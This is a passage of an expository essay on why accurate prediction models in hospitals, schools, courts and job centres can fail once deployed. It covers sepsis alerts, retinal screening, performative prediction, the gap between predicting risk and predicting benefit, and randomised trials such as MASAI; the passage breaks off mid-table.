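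Comparing hospitals that use the same model and the same definition gives better evidence on that. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once. A higher sepsis rate alone would not have worsened the model's ranking of patients, as the odds formula shows. The researchers suggested that sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. If so, P(x | y) has changed, because patients without sepsis look more like patients with it. They concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, although sepsis may be less common there.

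The second version is better but still varies between sites. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model to its own records:

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | Patients ranked correctly | Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
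| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The old version reached only 65% to 84% at the same sites. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The two health systems with only large referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, again had the weaker rankings. Local routines also mattered. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's.

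Tuning to local data seems sensible, but these results can't show how much it helps because all four systems did it. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston and counted 24 false alerts for every true one when they assessed each prediction separately. They also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. This lowered the rate of correct rankings from 62% to 53%, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later alerts. A hospital's alert settings can therefore make a model perform worse even if the patients and the model's scores stay the same.

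As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

### Unreadable photographs in Thai eye clinics

In use, Google's eye-screening model received inputs that differed from its training data. The model screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retina specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of those patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. The model could in principle give a result in ten minutes, and its accuracy in earlier tests was above 90%.

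In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the system. They visited eleven clinics over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses. They found that the model required better images than clinics with few resources could reliably provide. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

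At first, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image before analysing it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

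The quality check was a reasonable precaution, because a blurred or dark patch may hide signs of disease, and a model that graded the picture anyway could miss them. But rejecting the picture is a form of deferral, which only works if someone has time to take the case. If Thailand had met its target with this system, and a fifth of 2.7 million patients had needed an appointment because of a bad picture, each of the 200 specialists would have had 2,700 extra appointments a year. Any eye-screening device that works without a specialist has the same problem.

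The rule for rejected images also fully automated one step in a tool for nurses, since a rejection triggered a referral before anyone had judged the case. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team then had eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's records and refer only the patients who needed it. The model did not change, but fewer patients had to make unnecessary trips.

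The later results suggest that the model itself performed well in the new setting. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The model caught 91% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its work, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. These figures give little information about the burden of rejected images. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, a total that combines those with signs of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight.

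Thailand has continued with the technology. The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025) reports a plan to screen about a million people there over ten years.

### A risk score depends on past treatment

In both cases, the model was used in conditions that its developers hadn't planned for. A model can also cause the shift itself by changing how people treat the patients it makes predictions about.

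In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) explain why, using the example of a well-known model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its developers wanted to treat high-risk patients in hospital and send low-risk patients home. The model learned that people with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, but only because the hospital sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. As with the job seekers who had always received support, sending these patients home because of their low scores could have taken away the care that was keeping their risk low.

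The problem is clearer in symbols. If a stands for a treatment, and π(a | x) for how often doctors at the training hospital gave it to patients with record x, then the risk that a standard model learns is

P(y | x) = the sum, over all treatments a, of P(y | x, a) × π(a | x)

The doctors' habits, π, are part of the answer, although nothing on the screen mentions them. Suppose 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die without intensive care and 5% with it, and the hospital sends 90% of them there. The model learns a risk of

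0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

Suppose asthmatics have a 20% risk of death without intensive care and a 5% risk with it, and a hospital sends 90% of them to intensive care. For other patients the risks are 10% and 4%, and the hospital sends only 10% of them. A model trained on this hospital's records would learn a risk of 6.5% for asthmatics and 9.4% for other patients. It would therefore rank asthmatics as safer, even though they would be twice as likely to die without intensive care. At a hospital that sends only half its asthmatics to intensive care, their risk would be 12.5%, so the model's estimate of 6.5% would be wrong even for patients with identical illnesses. A difference in treatment policy is enough to change the relationship between patients' characteristics (x) and their outcomes (y).

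The developers of the pneumonia model proposed to repair such faults by hand. That works for a rule as odd as the one about asthma, because a doctor can recognise it as dangerous. Schulam and Saria argue that the method itself is at fault, and that a model for decision support should predict what would happen under a given action. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the risk if nobody intervenes, which they write as P(Y[∅] | x). They built a model that forecasts, for example, how a patient's lung capacity would change under different sequences of drugs. In their tests, the model's risk predictions didn't depend on the treatment policy in the training data, unlike those of standard models.

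This works only if the records contain every confounder, and no one can confirm that from the data. A doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked grey could bias the estimates, as the unrecorded references did for the bank. The records must also include some similar patients who did not get the treatment. If the hospital had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, its records could not show what happens to asthmatics who stay on the ward.

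### When predictions change what they predict

Putting a model into use changes the treatment policy again, so Liu and colleagues regard releasing a prediction model as an intervention, comparable to any other change in how an institution works.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if using it influences the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues replace the textbook's fixed distribution P with D(f), the distribution that arises once model f is in use. The loss that matters after release is then

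E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D(f)

so that changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it faces. A model f* is at a *stable point* if it has the lowest expected loss of all models on the data that f* itself produces. Retraining on those data would just give f* again.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 50% risk of some complication, and a treatment cuts the risk to 20%. Before release, 50 of the 100 develop the complication, so the model's precision, the share of flagged patients who develop it, is 50%. After release, doctors treat all the flagged patients and only 20 develop it. Measured precision drops to 20% because the model's flags led doctors to give a treatment that prevented 30 complications.

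If the developers now retrain the model on the new records, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating this group, half will fall ill, and the next retrained model will predict 50% again. The predictions will alternate between 20% and 50% for as long as the retraining continues, because neither figure is correct once doctors act on it.

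Retraining does settle down if people's response is more gradual. Suppose the share of these patients that doctors treat equals the predicted risk p, so that a prediction of 50% gets half of them treated. The rate of illness is then

0.5 − 0.3p

Starting at 50%, successive rounds of retraining give 35%, 39.5% and 38.2%, approaching a stable point of about 38.5%. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data change only a little when the model does. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data change in response to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β measures how quickly its slope can change. In the example with the 30% cut-off, a tiny change in the prediction can flip the treatment of all 100 patients, so a condition of this kind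 fails.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, because stability depends on accuracy on the resulting data, not on patients' health. At 38.5% the prediction is exactly right, but about 38 patients fall ill, when treating all of them would have reduced the number to 20.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

The opposite case is worse, because the model's accuracy can improve as patients come to harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) analyses models that doctors use to decide who is too ill to benefit from a treatment. If doctors withhold the treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do badly, and the forecast looks justified.

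Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and 60 die in the first group and 30 in the second. A model correctly predicts death rates of 60% and 30%. Doctors decide that treating patients like those in the first group is mostly futile, so they stop. Without treatment, 90 of every 100 such patients die. The treatment had been saving 30 of every 100, but the model was not built to predict the treatment's effect.

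Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 65% of pairs before this change and 81% after it (counting ties as half). A hospital that monitored only this figure would conclude that the model had improved. A calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted that 60% of the first group would die and 90% did. But if the developers then retrain the model, it will predict 90%, doctors will continue to withhold treatment, and 90% will continue to die. The predictions will then match the outcomes, so further retraining will leave the harmful policy in place.

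Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its release is useless for decisions, because its release can't have changed the outcomes. In the earlier example, if the model predicted a 50% risk and 50% of patients still fell ill after doctors began to use it, it would have helped nobody. Yet hospitals ordinarily take stable calibration as a sign that a model is working well.

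### How the two kinds of system react

A fully automated system repeats the same error in every similar case. If a lender's system underestimates the risk of a new type of borrower, it will keep approving them until someone intervenes. Loan officers who see the same score might make different mistakes, and some could notice in an interview that these borrowers are unusual. But they lose this advantage if they all rely on the score.

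An automated system's response to its own predictions is known in advance. If the rule is to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, the developers can work out which patients it will treat. With decision support, the data after release also depend on how staff react to the model. These reactions change over time, and records from before release can't contain them. The Michigan researchers' files couldn't have shown how doctors would respond to the hundredth false alarm, and no collection of high-quality retina scans would have shown nurses editing a rejected picture.

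Such reactions can also distort the usual measures. In the example with 100 flagged patients, suppose staff at first treat 90% of them, so 23 fall ill. After a year of false alarms about other patients, staff treat only 30%, and 41 fall ill. Measured precision has risen from 23% to 41%, which would look like progress if precision were the only measure reported. But the model and the patients are the same, and more people are falling ill because staff act on fewer of the model's warnings.

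### Monitoring and retraining

A hospital can easily track how many images a model rejects, how often a blood count is missing, or whether the average age of patients has changed, all without knowing patient outcomes. Tracking the share of rejected images would have revealed the problem in the Thai clinics within days.

Checking whether predictions are still correct takes longer, because the outcomes have to be known first, and it is simple only while nobody acts on the predictions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a test in which researchers trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 patient encounters from early 2023, then ran it at nine hospitals from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Its weekly performance showed no drift. This is good evidence that the model's performance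 held up over a gap of about a year between training and use, but the test can't show what would happen once doctors saw the alerts.

A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the model's output, is difficult to repeat after release. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of their model silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They describe drift caused by changes in clinicians' behaviour as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

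A drop in precision from 50% to 20% could therefore mean that the treatment works, that the patients have changed, or that the model never worked well at this hospital. An automatic safeguard that disabled any model with precision below 30% would shut down the successful model and leave the self-fulfilling one running.

To tell these explanations apart, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alert. The most direct way to find out is to hide the alert for some flagged patients chosen at random. If it did so for 20 of the 100, about 10 of the 20 would fall ill, compared with 16 of the other 80, and the difference would show that the tool was working. But about six of the patients who fell ill without the alert might have stayed well with it, and a sample of 20 is so small that the true rate of illness without alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Many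 hospitals would refuse to hide alerts once they believed the alerts saved lives. Hiding them is easier to justify before a general release, when nobody knows yet whether the tool helps.

Retraining raises the same difficulty. New data are needed when patients or treatments have changed, but they also contain the effects of the old model. Developers can at least record which score staff saw, whether an alert appeared and what treatment followed, and then estimate the risk without treatment as Schulam and Saria propose. Without these records, a retrained model can't distinguish patients who were never in danger from those the old model helped save.

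If an automated system treats every patient above its risk threshold, its records will include no untreated patients at that level of risk, so the developers have to make deliberate exceptions to learn what happens without treatment. With decision support, staff sometimes override the model and leave a flagged patient untreated. These cases provide some of the missing information, but they are a biased sample if staff withheld treatment because of something reassuring they saw at the bedside and didn't write down.

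## Does an accurate model lead to better outcomes?

Suppose an employment office has 100 places on a training programme and two groups of 100 job seekers. Everyone in group A has an 80% risk of long-term unemployment, which the programme would cut to 75%. Everyone in group B has a 40% risk, which it would cut to 20%. The office uses a model that accurately estimates each person's risk without the programme, with no error, and gives the places to the people at highest risk, who are all in group A.

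| Who gets the 100 places | Long-term unemployed in A | Long-term unemployed in B | Bad outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Group A, ranked first by risk | 75 | 40 | 5 |
| Group B, ranked first by benefit | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| People drawn by lot, about 50 from each group | 77.5 | 30 | 12.5 |

Ranking by risk prevents 5 bad outcomes and ranking by benefit prevents 20. Even a lottery would do more than twice as well as the model. Better predictions of risk can't fix this because the predictions are already perfect. The office needs a different quantity:

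risk(x) = P(y = 1 | x, no help)

benefit(x) = P(y = 1 | x, no help) − P(y = 1 | x, help)

Economists call the average benefit of treating people with given characteristics the conditional average treatment effect. It is the difference between their expected outcomes with and without treatment. A risk model estimates at most the outcome without treatment, and a model trained on ordinary records may not estimate even that, because past treatment affects the recorded outcomes.

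Often, for mundane reasons, the people at highest risk are not the ones an intervention would help most. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who is very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city. A tutor could do little about that, but might help a student stay who would otherwise leave because of poor grades.

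Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that scored people on unemployment insurance from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits. People with high scores had to attend employment and training services. The scores predicted this duration better than earlier models from other states did. But a study of the programme found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

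Liu and colleagues also analysed data from Cook County, Illinois, which for a time recommended supervised release for defendants whose risk scores passed a threshold. These defendants go home before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Supervision seemed to prevent missed hearings slightly more often among riskier defendants, which gives the threshold some justification. However, among racial groups, the estimated effect was largest on average for white non-Hispanic defendants. Ranking everyone by benefit would therefore have selected a different group for supervision, but Liu and colleagues don't think their estimates are strong enough to recommend doing so.

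Estimating benefit is also much harder than estimating risk, since nobody can observe the same person with and without help. A randomised trial would need about 80 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting group B's drop from 40% to 20%. It would need about 1,100 in each arm to detect group A's drop from 80% to 75%. Old records can replace a trial only if they cover similar people who went without help and record every confounder. Agencies often have a risk score already, so they use it instead of estimating benefit.

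### When ranking by risk is enough

In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that many decisions need only a prediction. In their example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know the chance of rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. But someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

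They express the difference as two parts of the payoff from an action:

change in payoff = (direct payoff of the action, given the outcome) + (value of a change in the outcome) × (effect of the action on the outcome)

An umbrella has no effect on whether it rains, so the second part is zero. The first part depends on whether it rains, and a forecast is enough to estimate it. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its value depends entirely on its causal effect on rain. The training programme is like the rain dance, because its whole purpose is to change the outcome that the model predicts.

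Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does a patient little good if they die soon afterwards from another cause. The researchers used data on 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation could have caused them.

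They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients with typical risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

Wang and colleagues object that the model doesn't predict who benefits most from a new joint. Some patients recover faster than others, and some would accept a high risk of dying within the year for the chance of walking without pain. They also point out that for each futile operation the policy avoided, it would turn away almost four people who would have survived the year.

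The count of people turned away overstates the loss, because each postponed operation goes to someone else who also needs one. But it matters whether the riskiest patients, if they survive, benefit more than their replacements. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This suggests that the riskiest patients did not need surgery more than others on average, though it can't show how an individual patient would weigh the risk.

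Ranking by risk can also work when the action does change the outcome. If help removes the same share s of everyone's risk, then

benefit(x) = s × risk(x)

and the two rankings are identical. In the training example the shares are very different, about 6% for group A and 50% for group B. Liu and colleagues give a more favourable case from Los Angeles County, where researchers predict who will become homeless so that the county can offer cash. If a large enough payment prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise lose their home, the county can ignore the small differences in how well it works.

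An agency may also want to reach the people who are worst off, even if others would gain more. Then group A's higher risk is a reason to help that group first. Liu and colleagues accept this aim as legitimate but want agencies to state and debate it. Otherwise an office can adopt it without deciding to, just because a risk score was available.

Even then, better prediction may not be the best use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares improving a model with having staff assess more people. In one example, an office wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population, can assess 20% of the population, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in how people fare. The paper's formula implies that the office finds about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising the explained variation to 45% would increase this to about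 54%, while assessing 40% of the population would increase it to about 69%.

The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, but the general pattern also held in records on hundreds of thousands of German job seekers. More assessments can be the worse choice if they cost far more than a better model. The comparison also treats false alarms as harmless, so it doesn't apply when extra assessments harm people, as unnecessary child abuse investigations might.

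Waiting for better predictions also means that help comes too late for some people. Suppose 20 pupils each have a 50% chance of leaving school every year. If the school waits two years to be sure who they are, about 15 will have left. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) proves in a simple model that the ranking of the remaining pupils by risk can get worse over time, even though the school knows more about each of them. This can happen because the pupils at highest risk are the easiest to identify and the first to leave. The case for acting early on a rough prediction is stronger when risk is more unequal.

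### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it is one of several reasons to distrust *predictive optimization*. The term covers systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when someone bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. It excludes programs that apply fixed eligibility rules for a benefit and programs that imitate human graders' marks on essays.

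They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones in detail. The eight include COMPAS, which scores US defendants, Allegheny County's child welfare tool and the lending company Upstart. Developers typically claimed that their systems were accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that undermine these claims. The gap between prediction and intervention is one, and proxy labels and distribution shift are two more. The other four are:

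- **Limits to prediction.** Much of what happens to people depends on chance or on facts that nobody records. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple model with two facts did nearly as well.
- **Unequal errors between groups.** When an outcome is more common in one group than another, a calibrated but imperfect model generally can't have the same false alarm rate in both.
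- **Difficulty of appeal.** People need an explanation and a way to correct errors. Providing these takes staff time and uses up some of the promised savings.
- **Gaming.** People change their behaviour to get a better score. A proposed US system would have given kidneys to the patients who stood to gain the most years of life from a transplant. Critics feared it would discourage some patients from looking after their kidneys, since failing at a younger age would improve their chances.

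A model's probabilities can be correct for two groups and still lead to unequal errors. Suppose a model gives every defendant a 60% or 20% risk of reoffending, and a court detains everyone at 60%. In one group of 200, 100 people are at each level. Of the 120 who would not reoffend, the court detains 40, or 33%. In the other group of 200, only 20 people are at 60%. Of the 152 who would not reoffend, the court detains 8, or 5%. A person who would not reoffend is therefore over six times as likely to be detained in the first group as in the second.

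Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight cases. In their 2023 draft, they conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. They say critics currently have to prove harm afterwards. The abstract of the 2024 version makes the milder claim that the systems fail on their own terms.

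The argument applies to both decision support and full automation, but to different degrees. Upstart reported that about three quarters of its loan decisions were fully automated, while COMPAS and the Allegheny tool advise people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is unclear when a person treats the score as one factor among several, and say that their criticism applies more strongly the closer a system comes to their definition. An adviser who knows that a student is moving away can ignore the alert, so the gap between prediction and benefit does less harm. But involving a person doesn't make the outcome more predictable, and it may make an appeal harder if it is unclear how much the score influenced that person.

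In *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, Johnson and Zhang (2022) had already raised what is probably the best objection to judging such systems in isolation. An agency that can't help everyone has to choose somehow, so an algorithm should be compared with the method it would replace. In US social policy, that method is often a set of categories rather than a caseworker's discretion. Officials choose which attributes deserve priority, simplify them (for example, by counting a household as poor if its income is below some line), and decide by hand how to combine the categories.

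Johnson and Zhang studied this method in waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for funding schools, and found drawbacks that researchers have neglected. The goals are often vague, and organised groups can win priority for their own members. A predictive model at least requires someone to write down the goal, and might reduce inequality.

In the training example, the model could make outcomes better or worse, depending on how the office assigned places before. If the office used to draw lots, switching to ranking by risk would cut the number of bad outcomes it prevents by more than half. If it used to favour whoever had been out of work longest, and these people were nearly all in group A, the model would change almost nothing. If it had given its places to people who didn't need them, the same model would improve outcomes.

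Wang and colleagues accept much of the criticism of categories but doubt that machine learning is the remedy. Simple scoring formulas that staff can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning, and agencies could test their existing rules. They also defend categories by pointing to early Covid vaccination in the US. Age groups captured much of the difference in risk, and officials could also give health workers priority, partly because those workers deserved it. People could understand the order, argue about it and plan for their turn. Where merit or need is too hard to predict, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

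In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (2025), Johnson and Zhang report that US parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional ways of allocating help in schools. Perceived fairness matters for legitimacy, but a procedure that seems fair can still send help to people it won't benefit.

The remaining disagreement is largely about who should have to produce the evidence. Coston and colleagues take a middle position. They worry that ordinary checklists are written as if a tool will go ahead, and only record whether developers have completed the steps. They want agencies to discuss first whether a predictive model is appropriate at all. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, has since moved further towards judging systems in context. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens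 to people. If so, neither side can settle the matter by examining the model alone, and an agency has to test what happens when people use it.

### From stored records to a trial

Developers can test a model in four stages, each more expensive than the last and closer to real use.

| Test | What it can show about decision support | What it can show about full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back cases | Whether the advice contains information about the label | How often the system would have been right on old cases |
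| Silent running, with the output hidden from staff | Whether accuracy holds up on live data, and how many alerts staff would receive | What the system would have done in each case, and where staff did something else |
| A study with users on past cases | Whether people understand the advice, and when they follow it wrongly | How well people do without it, as a standard for the system to meet |
| A randomised trial of the tool in use | Whether giving the tool to these staff improves outcomes | Whether automation improves outcomes, but only if one arm runs without staff decisions |

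How much the early tests can show depends on whether the action changes the outcome. Grading a photograph of a retina doesn't change whether the retina is diseased, so a silent test on enough good photographs can establish fairly well how often an automated grader would be right, though it can't show whether patients would then get treatment. For the training programme, a silent test could confirm that the risks are 80% and 40%, but it couldn't show that the places should go to group B.

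Studies on past cases let researchers run tests that would be unethical on a ward. Because they know the right answers, they can include cases where the model is wrong and count how many doctors follow it. They can also show the same scan with and without advice. But the doctors know their mistakes won't harm a patient, and they are probably less rushed than usual. Researchers also often include far more sick patients than a clinic would see. A doctor who sees cancer in one scan in 10 may take an alert more seriously than one who sees it in one in 200. The results are most useful for improving a tool's design before a trial.

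Only the trial compares what happens to people with and without the tool. Before-and-after comparisons are weaker because other things change at the same time. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state introduced risk scores widely, but they caution that the effects of scores are hard to separate from those of the wider reforms that tend to accompany them. New Jersey was also moving away from cash bail.

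Trials of decision support can also underestimate its effect if they randomise individual patients. A nurse who sees alerts for half of their patients may learn what the alerts respond to and use that knowledge when treating the other half. Randomising whole clinics avoids this but requires many more patients, since people at the same clinic tend to be alike. A successful trial of decision support doesn't show that full automation would work, because staff may have rejected the worst advice and the system hasn't been tested without them.

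### Trials in schools and job centres

Wisconsin's public schools have used a dropout warning system since 2012. It predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate and sends the scores to schools, which decide what to do. Its makers want the pupils it flags to graduate, which would make the predictions wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites graduation warnings as a case where a prediction's influence on the outcome, called a performative effect, is desirable but makes the model harder to evaluate.

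*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. Nobody had randomised the warnings, so the paper used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of the score at which the system labels someone high risk. These pupils are almost identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label.

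The scores sorted pupils well by their chance of graduating, but the label had little effect. The estimates were consistent with both no increase in graduation and an increase of a few percent. The design measures the effect only near the cut-off, and warnings might do more for pupils at much higher risk. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the data lacked information on what schools did after a warning. The null result could mean that schools ignored the warnings, had nothing useful to offer, or were already helping the same pupils.

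Perdomo and colleagues favour an explanation that would hold even if the scores were highly accurate and schools could offer effective help. Dropout in Wisconsin depends heavily on which school and district a pupil attends. If most pupils in a poor district are at risk, helping everyone there reaches almost the same people as identifying at-risk pupils individually. They question how much individual predictions add where inequality drives the outcome.

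Other early warning systems have done better on shorter-term goals. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that they can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Attendance is easier to influence than graduation, and a school can see it change within months.

The Georgia State University trial is the most encouraging result in education. It was part of an experiment at eleven US universities with low-income students and those who were the first in their families to attend college. Half received the usual advising. The other half also got a dedicated adviser, regular reviews of their degree plan, and early alerts that came partly from a predictive model. After six years, the graduation rate at Georgia State was 7 percentage points higher for students in the programme, or roughly 34 extra graduates among 488 students. Because these students received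 the alerts together with the other support, the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model.

Across all eleven universities, however, the programme had no detectable effect. The final evaluation, Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, covers 10,037 students and reports a 70% graduation rate in both groups. At the University of California, Riverside, students in the programme were 5 percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. Ithaka S+R treated a result as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. By that standard, a programme with no effect would still appear to have one at about one of the eleven universities on each outcome.

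Chance may not fully explain Georgia State's gain, since it was the only university to run the programme for six years instead of three. The gain was also concentrated among Black students, who received a relatively large amount of advising and graduated at a rate 15 percentage points higher than Black students in the control group. This fits the idea that sustained advising works, but it provides less evidence for the model, because most of the programme's advisers had 150 students or fewer, far below the usual caseload. To isolate the model's contribution, the trial would have needed a third group with the same advisers and no alerts.

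Schechtman and colleagues used records of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State to test whether advisers drew on information that an algorithm would lack. They compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, and found that for five kinds of action, the advisers' choices were still related to how the students later fared. They estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on something missing from the data. Notes from the meetings mention money problems, family circumstances and career plans. The test can't prove expertise, since an intervention may be related to a student's outcome because the intervention changed that outcome. But it gives some reason to doubt that a university could get the same result from the alerts without the advisers.

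A Swiss experiment with caseworkers at employment offices tested the kind of advice the training example calls for. The tool estimated how well each available programme would work for a particular job seeker and recommended the best. Researchers randomised which caseworkers could see the recommendations. According to Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers largely ignored them, so the experiment provided very little evidence about whether the recommendations were right. Assigning people to programmes automatically would have ensured that the recommendations were followed, but it would also have overruled any caseworkers who had good reasons to disagree.

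### Trials in medicine

Low uptake also limited the effect of an AI stethoscope in the TRICORDER trial, which *The Lancet* published in 2026. The device records heart sounds and electrical signals, which its software analyses for signs of heart failure and two other heart conditions. Researchers gave it to 96 general practices in the UK and compared them with 109 that carried on as usual. Practices with the stethoscope did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall. After a year, around 70% of them had stopped using it or rarely used it.

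Trials usually compare everyone offered a tool with everyone not offered it, which keeps the two groups comparable. Roughly,

measured effect = share of eligible cases in which staff use the tool × average effect when they do

If a tool would find 20 extra cases per 100 patients examined, but staff use it for one eligible patient in ten, the trial will show only two extra cases per 100 eligible patients.

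Patients whom doctors examined with the device were about 2.3 times as likely to get a diagnosis of heart failure as similar patients at the other practices. This suggests that the stethoscope can help, but the figure probably overstates how much. Doctors chose whom to examine, and they may have used the device when a patient seemed ill in ways that the records didn't capture. The disappointing overall result is more relevant to a health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscopes, unless the service has a plan to get doctors to use them.

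The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided this problem by making the software part of the routine, so nobody had to remember to use it. The trial randomised about 106,000 women attending breast screening. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as usual. In the other arm, software first scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

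In earlier results, the new arrangement cut the number of readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many of these were missed by screening or grow fast.

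There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths, which would take many more years.

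MASAI is strong evidence for this particular division of work. The software decided on its own whether a mammogram needed a second reader, and it helped radiologists decide whether to recall the woman. Every arm of the trial used radiologists, so the result doesn't show that screening would be safe without them. It does show that a trial can test automating a single step while people still make the decision that matters most to the patient.

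### Judging the judges

MASAI's researchers could eventually learn about cancers in both arms. Trials of risk scores in courts are harder to evaluate because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have attended a hearing. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised field experiment on how a pretrial risk score affects judges' decisions, in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly selecting the cases in which the judge saw the score. In a follow-up, Ben-Michael and colleagues, including Imai, examined whether seeing the score made the decisions more accurate.

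Their method relies on a convenient cancellation. Suppose each arm has 1,000 defendants, and judges either release or detain them:

| | Released | Released and missed hearing | Released and attended | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 700 | 120 | 580 | 300 |
| Judge with the score | 740 | 130 | 610 | 260 |

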